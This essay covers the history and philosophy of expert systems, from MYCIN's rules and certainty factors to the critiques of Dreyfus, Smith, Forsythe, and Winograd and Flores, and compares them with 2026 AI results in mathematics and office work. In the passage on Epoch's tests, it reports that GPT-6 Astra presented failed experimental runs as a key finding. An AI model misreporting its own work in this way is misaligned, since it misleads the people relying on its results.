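# Expert systems, human judgement and the control of interpretation in computer-aided decisions

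## What was an expert system, and why did critics say it automated judgement?

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions in a narrow field from a stored set of facts and if-then rules. Its builders get most of these by questioning human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University developed the approach from the mid-1960s. In the 1980s companies and governments adopted it for tasks such as diagnosing patients, configuring computer orders and estimating whether a rock formation might hold oil, and for a few years many people thought it was the future of artificial intelligence. Critics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, objected, roughly, that such programs treated judgement as something one could write down, store and run.

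Whether that is fair depends largely on what the programs did. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, is the best example to look at. Its builders described it at length, including its awkward parts, in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a 1984 book edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. In his *Foreword* to the book, the computer scientist Allen Newell called MYCIN the granddaddy of expert systems, though he added that the Stanford laboratory itself gave that honour to DENDRAL, its earlier program for identifying chemical structures.

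### The parts of the program

The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field. The inference engine is a general procedure that selects rules and applies them to the case, and it contains no medical knowledge. Because the two were separate, the team could add or change a medical rule without rewriting the rest of the program. MYCIN also had an explanation facility, which let a doctor question the program about its conclusions.

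By 1978 the knowledge base held almost 500 rules. William van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of them, Rule 36, which in plain English runs as follows:

- If the organism is Gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain laboratory dye),
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that shows how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

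MYCIN used its rules backwards. It started with a question it had to answer, found the rules that could answer it, and then looked for the information those rules required. To identify an organism, for example, it retrieved every rule that drew a conclusion about identity, including Rule 36. Rule 36 required the organism's stain, shape and response to oxygen. If other rules could supply one of these, the program tried them first, unless it was a laboratory result, in which case the program asked the doctor directly. If the doctor didn't know the answer, the program skipped the rule and went on to the next.

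The whole consultation grew out of a single "goal rule" in this way. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces the beginning of the chain:

1. The goal rule recommends drugs if the patient has an organism that requires treatment.
2. Another rule states that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment.
3. A further rule states that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
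4. No rule infers which part of the body a sample came from, so the program prints a question to the doctor.

In the sample session that van Melle reproduces, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The doctor reports a Gram-negative rod of unknown identity and gives the gut as the suspected point of entry, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After about fifty questions, the program lists four organisms that treatment should cover and recommends one drug, gentamicin, at a dose calculated for him.

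At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain towards the goal, and typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. This was remarkably open for its time, and more open than many later systems. But the explanation consisted of the rules themselves, so a doctor who wondered why Rule 36 carried 0.6 and not 0.8 would have had to ask the specialist who supplied it.

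### Adding up the evidence

Often more than one rule supported the same conclusion, and the program then had to combine their certainty factors. For two positive factors the formula is

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1).

If another rule, based on different evidence, supports *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.4 and Rule 36 then adds its 0.6, the combined factor is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. This can be read as Rule 36 closing six tenths of the 0.6 gap that the first rule left between belief and certainty. Applying the two rules in the opposite order gives the same answer, and no number of uncertain rules can push the total past 1.

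The program also accounted for doubt about the facts. It multiplied a rule's factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. If the doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but gave the response to oxygen a certainty of only 0.7, Rule 36 would contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the combined figure would drop to about 0.65.

This arithmetic had faults that the builders found themselves. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the book's chapter on the subject, gives the example of eight or nine rules that together raise a hypothesis to 0.999. If one contrary rule had a strength of 0.8, the early version simply subtracted it, leaving 0.199. The program disregarded any belief below 0.2, so one contrary rule could cancel any amount of support. Around 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence, which raised the result in the same case to about 0.99. Heckerman and Shortliffe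 later described the method's theoretical and practical limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended networks grounded in probability theory instead.

The critics' case depends less on the formula than on what went into the numbers. Some factors came from published statistics on disease. Most, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, mixed the likelihood of a conclusion with the harms and benefits of acting on it. The chapter's example is a rule about burned patients that points to *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other bacteria that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to ensure the program would not miss it. This is probably sound medicine, but it involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and a doctor who saw only the number could not separate that judgement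 from the evidence.

### How the rules got in

The team called the work of filling the knowledge base "knowledge engineering", a phrase that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the Stanford project. A knowledge engineer learned enough of the specialist's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, agreed with the specialist on the relevant concepts, and turned the answers into rules. The chapter *Knowledge Engineering* describes the cycle that followed. The specialist proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check for problems, and the specialist tried new cases until the program made a mistake and the cycle began again. The builders regarded this process as a bottleneck, and it remained one.

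A 1974 transcript in the same chapter shows how the translation changed an expert's words. The user types in a rule for *Bacteroides*, and one of its conditions is that "you think" the organism entered through the gut. The program prints the rule back for approval with the condition that the point of entry *is* the gut, and the user approves it. The rule now refers to a property of the organism instead of a physician's suspicion. A doctor in a later consultation can still express doubt, but only by attaching a number to the answer, as the doctor in van Melle's sample session did.

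The builders had also assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the rest, which turned out to be only partly true. Some experts wanted to see similar rules before they chose a certainty factor, because they found it easier to rank pieces of evidence than to give one an absolute number. Van Melle also reports that some experts thought writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. The specialists thus changed how they described their work, and in some cases perhaps how they did it.

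The MYCIN team's first grant application, in 1973, proposed a system to advise physicians and listed the acquisition of "judgmental knowledge" among its aims. According to Shortliffe, some questions require inference even from a clinician, such as whether a bacterium in a sample was a contaminant or whether an earlier drug had worked. MYCIN tried to answer these with its own rules and asked the doctor only when the rules fell short. One of Shortliffe's stated goals was to acquire enough rules that the program would no longer need to ask. The doctor could still reject the final advice, but would make fewer of the judgements behind it as the rules were extended.

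### The promises of the 1980s

MYCIN never entered routine medical use, although specialists rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford doctors. It was influential because its method seemed likely to work in any field with experts to question.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers, machines designed to draw logical inferences from large stores of knowledge at great speed. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to American readers in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), partly as a warning. In its review, The New York Times (1983) said the book's message was that Japan had committed to producing, within a decade, computers so powerful that they would amount to a new form of wealth. Creative Computing (1984) printed a similar account, in which knowledge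 was the "miracle product" that Japan would package and sell as other countries sell food or energy. The book's jacket, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, promised machines able to "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments". This wording is decent evidence of what the public heard, but not of what Feigenbaum and McCorduck believed. Feigenbaum was also not a neutral observer, because his own laboratory had started the field.

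In response, the United States opened its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about a billion dollars on it over ten years, and Britain funded its own programme. But in his 1984 essay *Artificial Intelligence*, David Bolter thought the field as a whole was years or even decades from fulfilling its economic and military promise, though he expected highly specialised expert systems to have some effect soon.

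Bolter was closer to being right. The boom faded from the late 1980s, mostly for practical reasons. Many expert systems ran on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp, and ordinary desktop machines undercut them. Companies found that rule bases took a great deal of specialists' time to fill and maintain, and that connecting them to existing databases required the same programming skills as any other software. Japan's project produced research but no commercial success. The technique survived in rule engines that large software firms built into ordinary business programs, where they went on making decisions without being called artificial intelligence. This matters more to the critics' argument than the collapse of the market, because a rule that settles someone's case has the same effect whatever the software is called.

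### Technical rationality, and what "judgement" means

The dispute over programs had an older dispute about decisions behind it. Technical rationality is the view that good decisions consist in choosing efficient means to given ends by explicit, general rules. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished action that weighs means against ends from action that follows a value for its own sake, and who saw modern bureaucracy as a system of calculable rules. In the 1960s the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted much of Weber's description but worried that this way of making decisions was spreading. He argued that people need to discuss with each other how they should live together, and that a society that treats such questions as technical problems hands them to experts. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, gave the view its name in *The Reflective Practitioner*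 (1983). He objected that professionals rarely receive a well-formed problem. Much of their skill goes into working out what the problem is, and a theory about choosing the best means can't help them until they have done that.

The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, in *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, finds the same pattern in whole societies. He describes modern institutions as exchanging equivalents, classifying people and things so as to apply rules to them, and trying to measure and improve efficiency. An expert system closely fits the part about classification and rules, since it sorts a case under predefined headings and applies whatever rules match. MYCIN fits the definition of technical rationality less well, because its ends were not simply given and the experts had put some of them into the certainty factors.

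The word "decision" covers three activities: calculation, interpretation and judgement. Suppose a school deducts five marks for each day that an essay is late. If a pupil's essay arrives three days late, the teacher takes off fifteen marks. This is calculation, which applies fixed steps to given values and produces the same result whoever does it. Suppose instead that the pupil sent a file on time, but it was the wrong file. The teacher has to settle what counts as handing in an essay before working out any penalty. This is interpretation, which means deciding what facts, words or rules mean in a situation, including which of them matter. Now suppose the pupil spent those three days at a hospital with a dying parent and never asked for an extension. The rule and the facts are clear, but the teacher must still decide whether to apply the penalty, and may have to defend the choice to the head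 and to other pupils. This is judgement, which means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, and answering for the decision.

MYCIN's calculations relied on interpretations that people had already made. One of its questions was whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate". MYCIN then applied its rules as if the doctor at the keyboard and the expert who wrote them meant the same thing by the word. Its builders knew about this ambiguity and encouraged rule writers to add clarifications, but conceded in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they could not guarantee to remove it.

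The dispute over "automated judgement" is therefore partly about what "judgement" means. By judgmental knowledge, the MYCIN team meant rules of thumb, which usually work but carry no guarantee. The program was designed to automate judgement in that sense, which need not have been controversial. The critics used the word for what a person does when the rules of thumb conflict or none applies. The builders also did not claim to have copied the physician's mind. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether they were modelling how doctors think or how doctors ought to think, they said neither. They wanted good decisions that doctors could follow. People still disagree about whether a program built from rules of thumb leaves out anything important, and about who ends up dealing with what it leaves out.

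### Three separate charges

Bolter wrote that opponents such as Dreyfus and Weizenbaum found the comparison between minds and computers "absurd or dangerous, or both". It helps to consider these objections separately, because a program too crude to judge is dangerous mainly if people let it decide anyway, and the danger then comes from how people use it.

One criticism is that the programs cannot judge. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, argued this most forcefully. The computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, reached a related conclusion through a different argument. Because the criticism is about what rules and computers can do, evidence of how well the programs perform is relevant, although a critic may reply that getting the right answer in familiar cases is not yet judgement.

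A different objection is that the programs take control from the people who use them or live under their decisions. Feenberg's work falls mostly under this objection. Bolter touched on the same worry when he remarked that machines since the steam engine have moved human controllers further from the process they control. The objection can apply even when a program does its job well, so testing it means looking at workplaces and offices, and at who may overrule whom.

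Weizenbaum's main argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was that people ought not to give some decisions to computers, even if computers could make them. This is a moral claim, so error rates cannot refute it, but anyone defending it must explain which decisions it covers and why patients or claimants should accept worse decisions in order to uphold it.

A much better MYCIN would weaken the Dreyfus brothers' argument but wouldn't affect Weizenbaum's objection. It might well make Feenberg's worry more pressing, because a hospital has more reason to make its doctors follow a program that is nearly always right.

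## Can expert judgement be written down as rules, and does it matter now that systems learn?

In August 1985 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Los Angeles on how far expert systems could go. Stuart Dreyfus argued that a program built from an expert's rules could become competent at a task and would then get no further. With him on the panel were Terry Winograd, who was already looking for a different use for computers, the computer scientist Brian Smith, and Randall Davis, who had worked on MYCIN. *AI Magazine* printed their statements in 1989 as *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?*

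Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus made the case at full length in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Their argument depends on an account of how people learn a skill, which the brothers first set out in a 1980 report for the United States Air Force.

### Five stages of skill

The brothers' main example is learning to drive:

1. The novice follows rules about features that anyone can pick out without experience. A learner changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour.
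2. The advanced beginner has met enough real cases to notice things that nobody defined in advance, such as the sound of an engine under strain, and uses them alongside the taught rules.
3. The competent performer has too many facts to attend to, so chooses a plan, and the plan settles which facts matter. A driver coming off a motorway considers the speed, the road surface and how late it is, and works out whether to slow down.
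4. The proficient performer sees at once what is going on but still has to think about what to do. On a wet bend the driver feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or just ease off.
5. The expert sees what is going on and responds, usually without comparing alternatives. The driver's foot simply comes off the accelerator.

In chess, a novice adds up the fixed values of the pieces, a competent player decides to attack the king and accepts weaknesses elsewhere, and a master looks at the board and sees a move. Stuart Dreyfus, who had captained his college chess team, thought he and the mathematicians on the team had got stuck at the competent stage because they insisted on working everything out.

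Learners also become more involved as they improve. A novice can blame the rule when a move fails, but a competent performer chose the plan and so feels responsible for the result. The brothers believed that people who stay detached don't reach the later stages.

Their most striking evidence is a small experiment with the chess master Julio Kaplan. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and he still more than held his own. The brothers also cited a study of Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. When researchers tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors didn't follow that order themselves.

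Kaplan's games suggest that a master can play well without deliberate calculation, at least at high speed. They can't rule out an unconscious rule-like process, and masters do calculate when they have more time. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), accepted that expert intuition is real but found little support for separate stages. That lack of support is a problem for anyone who uses the model to grade nurses or teachers, as many training programmes have. It matters less for the argument about programs, which requires only that experts work differently from beginners.

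### Why a program would stop at competence

The brothers argue that asking specialists for rules, as MYCIN's builders did, makes the specialists behave like beginners. Experts respond to a situation because it resembles others they have dealt with, and they have no list of features that explains the resemblance. When pressed for a rule, they give one they remember from training but no longer use. Competent performers rely on such rules, so a program that holds only these rules will perform at their level.

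In *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck similarly describe specialists who, shown a tidy rule, reply that it stops being true once you have seen enough patients. At that point, they wrote, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases". They took this as a reason for the knowledge engineer to keep looking for underlying rules. The Dreyfus brothers thought the special cases were the expertise and that there were no underlying rules to find.

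An older philosophical argument, which Hubert Dreyfus took largely from Ludwig Wittgenstein, supports the same conclusion. Someone has to recognise when a rule applies. One can write another rule for that, but then someone has to recognise when the new rule applies, and so on. People end this regress because at some point they just see what the situation is, whereas a program relies either on what its designers fixed in advance, such as what counts as an "adequate" dose, or on a person's answer.

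The brothers did allow exceptions. One was XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a computer order needed and how they fitted together. The brothers thought a program could do this as well as anyone, because the job consisted of working through combinations and even experienced staff had no intuition to fall back on.

The evidence from the 1980s only partly fits the brothers' argument. INTERNIST-I, a program for diagnosing internal diseases, supports it. In a 1982 test on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses, the program missed 18, the hospital's own doctors missed 15 and the specialists who had discussed the cases in print missed 8. MYCIN is harder to reconcile with the argument because it did so well in the test against Stanford's doctors. A defender of the brothers could reply that everyone in that test worked from written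 summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. That is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the brothers' claim. If a program matches specialists once the case is on paper, the ceiling applies to reading the situation and may not apply to what comes afterwards.

The brothers' account of how experts think also doesn't establish that rules give worse results. Even if experts don't use rules, rules might still produce answers as good as theirs. A program never gets tired or forgets a condition, and even simple formulas have matched professionals at many kinds of prediction.

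### What the rules left out

Brian Smith's contribution to the panel applies to any program, however capable. When programmers prove mathematically that a program is correct, they prove that it does what its specification requires. The specification describes a model, a simplified picture of the world containing only the objects and properties that the designers thought relevant. No proof shows that the model fits the world, because the world isn't expressed in the formal language that a proof requires.

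Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives the example of the American early-warning radar in Greenland, which reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after picking up the moon rising over Norway. Nothing had malfunctioned, but nobody had thought to include the moon in the model. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which the model also didn't include.

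MYCIN had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and no ally of Dreyfus, pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that if a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's gut, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would deal with the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of dehydration long before then. A proof that MYCIN had chained its rules together perfectly would not reveal this mistake. McCarthy concluded that programs needed much more everyday knowledge, written in formal language, such as the fact that treatment is pointless if the patient dies first. Smith's argument implies that the enlarged program would still rely on a model, with limits in different places.

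The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied how such models came about. From 1986 she did fieldwork among people who built expert systems, attending their meetings and watching them question experts. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) she says they treated knowledge as a substance in the expert's head that an interviewer could "extract". They usually interviewed one expert, took that person's account more or less at face value, and seldom watched the work being done. This leaves out what the expert does without noticing and what the expert gets from other people, such as a colleague who knows about odd cases. It also hides the possibility that another specialist might have given different rules.

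For *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence*, also from 1993, Forsythe asked the builders about their own jobs. They told her their real work was writing programs and solving problems. Her notes showed them spending much of the day in meetings, on the telephone, answering messages and looking after machines, but they hardly counted any of this as work. They described even their own expertise incompletely, so they probably weren't careless with the doctors in particular.

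Forsythe later joined a team building a program to explain migraine to newly diagnosed patients. She found that many of them secretly feared their doctors had missed a brain tumour, and their main question was whether they were going to die. As she reports in *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), the prototype gave them no way to ask it. Doctors had supplied most of the program's content, and a doctor who has diagnosed migraine considers that question settled.

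Forsythe's evidence is much more detailed than the brothers', but it supports a slightly different claim, that the rules written in the 1980s left out a lot of what experts did. Most of what she found missing was missing because no one had looked for it. A team could write a better program by watching experts at work, consulting several of them, and asking patients what worries them. Fieldwork can't settle the brothers' question of whether anyone could have written down everything the experts did.

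### The builders reply

Randall Davis told the panel that the same questions apply to human experts. A doctor also works from a simplified picture of disease and meets cases that don't fit it, and nobody can prove a doctor correct. Hospitals deal with this through examinations, supervision, and referral to someone who knows more. Davis therefore saw incomplete knowledge as something to manage in both programs and people, and not as a reason to give up on expert systems.

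Davis's reply seems right but incomplete, and most safety engineering takes a similar approach. Managing ignorance depends on somebody noticing it. The officers in 1960 could bring in a fact from outside the warning system because they read newspapers. A doctor faced with cholera doesn't need a rule saying that dehydration kills. MYCIN could not tell that a case lay outside its field unless its builders had foreseen that sort of case. Davis's reply therefore works better for a program used alongside a knowledgeable person than for one working alone, and how much that person can catch is a separate empirical question.

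Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made a ruder version of the same point in 1968. In his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human" fallacy, which is holding a machine to a standard that people don't meet either. He had also arranged a game in 1967 between Dreyfus and a chess program called Mac Hack, which Dreyfus lost. The loss was weak evidence against Dreyfus, since he was an amateur and had not said that computers would never play chess. The charge of double standards was more serious, because critics did tend to compare the average program with the expert on a good day.

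Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, argued in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that people know very little about how their own minds work. If so, experts who can't state any rules may still be following procedures that they can't inspect. Herbert Simon had a more specific theory. He and William Chase estimated in the 1970s that a chess master can recognise tens of thousands of patterns of pieces, each linked in memory to a promising move. On this view, intuition is just recognition, and one could in principle program it as a very long list of if-then pairs.

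The Dreyfus brothers agreed that chess masters recognise a vast number of positions, but denied that each pattern could be defined by a list of features. Two positions look alike to a master because of what is going on in them, and that determines which features matter. In 1986 nobody could write down the tens of thousands of patterns to test whether they were enough, so the disagreement was hard to resolve until there were machines that did not need the patterns written down.

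### Learning from examples

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this millions or billions of times. In reinforcement learning the system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Neither method requires an expert to state rules for the task, so the knowledge engineer's interview is no longer part of the process.

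That leaves a gap in the brothers' argument that a program would stop at competence because it held only the rules that experts could state. If skill doesn't require explicit rules, a machine may be able to acquire it without them too. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given the rules of chess and no human advice on how to play well. After training by playing against itself, it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It still searched far more than any human master does, but much of its strength came from a learned evaluation of which positions were promising, which is close to what the brothers had said rules could not supply.

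Hubert Dreyfus's criticism was aimed at rules about the subject matter, in which each symbol stands for something a person would recognise, like the stain and shape in MYCIN's Rule 36. A neural network also follows rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and Dreyfus never denied that a computer following such rules could be intelligent. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he allowed that a digital machine might, in principle, simulate the physical processes of a brain.

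In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers welcomed the revival of neural networks, which they thought might show that a system can cope with a domain without having a theory of it. In 2007, Hubert Dreyfus said of the older, symbolic research programme, with some justification, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

But they did not conclude that networks would become experts. A trained network has to extend what it learned to new cases of the same type, and any set of examples fits many definitions of "the same type". The brothers told a story about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on one day and those without on another. The story may well be a legend, but researchers have since documented many real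 cases like it. The brothers thought a network would share our sense of similarity only if it had something like our needs, emotions, culture and body. Otherwise it would often generalise in ways that made no sense to us.

The argument had moved from rules to relevance, and large language models are evidence against the prediction it made in its new form. Developers train these models first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing, and then on tasks and human feedback. The writing seems to carry much of our sense of similarity. A current model doesn't need a rule saying that treatment is pointless if the patient is dead, and no one had to write McCarthy's common sense in logic. A follower of Dreyfus can say that Dreyfus was right about where common sense comes from, since the models acquired it second-hand from creatures with bodies and needs. But he was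 wrong, or at least much too pessimistic, about how much of it a machine could pick up without living a human life.

Learned systems are less open to inspection than the older rule-based ones. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY and read the rule it was applying. A neural network has no such rule to display, and when a language model writes out its reasons, they may not match the process that produced the answer. In this respect learned systems are more like the expert described by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who judges by intuition rather than by stated rules, than like MYCIN.

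### Proofs and office work in late 2026

In mathematics, AI systems can now go beyond what human experts had achieved. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof's version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's systems have proved the central open problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between elementary particles. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

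The brothers could not very plausibly treat this like XCON, as a case where calculation happens to work. Mathematicians had done calculations related to the Riemann hypothesis for over a century and a half. Finding the approach that works, among all those that lead nowhere, is what people usually mean by mathematical intuition.

Smith's argument holds up better here than the Dreyfus brothers' does. A proof is an almost pure case of correctness relative to a model, because mathematics involves almost nothing outside the model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved is the one mathematicians had been asking about. Linford reports that OpenAI-appointed physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof. The job left to people is much larger in most professional work, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes a good report or a good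 treatment plan.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, has tested models on some of its own work, which is of this less tidy kind. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

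In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch scored the models' output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

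In general, Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. Mantell and Stewart give designing informative experiments and interpreting the results as examples of such judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, where an Epoch designer made a simple one. This second case closely resembles the brothers' worry about generalisation, because the model had the examples but missed what they had in common.

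Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard for employees either, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A high benchmark score therefore doesn't yet guarantee work an employer would accept. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint as a user in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what the user wanted. He is one commentator with strong opinions, but his description fits Epoch's results.

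These results call for some caution because they come from a small number of tasks at one organisation, which set the standard and marked the work. The tasks also allowed only a single attempt without feedback, which is not how new employees learn a job. The gap is closing, too. Epoch had to drop one chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 already did it acceptably most of the time.

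Models do not always do better at tasks that follow rules than at tasks that need judgement. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's own figures for its coding agents. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, which sounds like a job for an expert, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though that sounds like engineering to a specification.

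### Bodies, new situations and stakes

The brothers could give up the premise about rules and keep others. One is Hubert Dreyfus's long-held view that intelligence requires a body, because what we notice depends on what we can reach, lift or bump into. The proofs show that a machine can have at least one demanding kind of expertise without a body. Even physical skill now looks less special than it did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Because the robot was simulated, the premise may still hold for a good deal of manual work, such as turning a patient in bed, but it is weak as a general condition on intelligence.

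Recognising that a situation is of a new kind is harder to assess. ARC-AGI-3, a test designed for roughly this purpose, puts the system into small game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to discover the aim as well as the means. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Fortune (2026) adds that the model scored 99.9% with a powerful harness (a set of tools built around the model) and 63% with the standard one. Both scores are high, but the difference suggests that some of the ability to cope with new worlds lay in the tools. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes a practical task that MYCIN could not have attempted. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, with no public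 instructions available as far as he could tell, and it worked out how and wrote six games at the first try.

In both of these cases, though, the system had detected that it faced something unfamiliar. But in GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment, the results looked ordinary, and the model needed to recognise that they might not be. The officers questioned the radar warning in this way in 1960, and this is the part of the brothers' claim with the best support in 2026.

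Original research may belong here too. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a new training technique as good as a recently published one they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In the survey of OpenAI researchers that *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* covers, most thought they were still better than the models at choosing research directions. One agreed but was not at all sure that this would stay true for long. That doubt seems sensible, given how badly earlier predictions of a ceiling on what AI can do have fared.

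The brothers' remaining premise was that people become experts partly because outcomes matter to them. They are elated when a plan works and lie awake over their mistakes. Reinforcement learning has a thin equivalent, since a low score changes the system's later behaviour. But the premise is a weak explanation of how skill develops, because systems that lose nothing by being wrong have proved theorems that people badly wanted to prove but could not. Stakes still matter to judgement in the sense of deciding and then answering for the decision. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may have to face the family, explain the choice to colleagues and perhaps give up practising. Judgement in this sense includes that exposure, and a model would not gain it by scoring higher on any of these tests.

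## What did Winograd and Flores propose instead of a machine that thinks?

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores thought that designers would do better to help people talk to each other than to build machines that think. Taking responsibility for what one says is central to their alternative, and they thought only people could do this.

Winograd came to this view as an artificial intelligence researcher. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks in a simulated world, and many researchers took it as a sign that computers would soon understand language. Flores had been minister of economics and then of finance in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, where he helped lead a project that applied cybernetics, the theory of feedback and control, to practical management. In the book's preface they write that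 they want to dissolve questions such as "Can computers think?" more than to answer them. They wanted a better way to design computers, because "in designing tools we are designing ways of being".

### Understanding against a background

Winograd and Flores called the view they opposed the rationalistic tradition. Winograd traced its history in a 1987 lecture, *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, which appears in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). René Descartes looked for a systematic method of reasoning, Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of addition, and Gottfried Leibniz hoped that philosophers would one day settle disputes by calculation. The tradition's standard procedure for deciding what to do, which MYCIN followed closely, is to describe the situation as a set of objects with well-defined properties, find general rules about such objects, and apply the rules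 logically.

The trouble starts with describing a situation, which already means interpreting it. In one of the book's examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. A second person says yes and, when the first can't find any, explains that it is in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true but doesn't help a thirsty person. The Meaningness web page *purpose of meaning* describes two people lost in the desert who find an aubergine growing in a broken refrigerator and would be delighted with the same answer. The meaning of "water" depends on what the speakers are doing and what they need, and nobody could list all the possibilities in advance.

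Winograd and Flores called this mostly unstated understanding the background, and took their account of it from the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer. Gadamer called it "prejudice", in the literal sense of judging beforehand. He thought that people who got rid of all their prejudices would see nothing, because nothing would stand out as mattering. Winograd and Flores concluded that people can never make all their implicit beliefs explicit, because any attempt to state one assumption relies on others.

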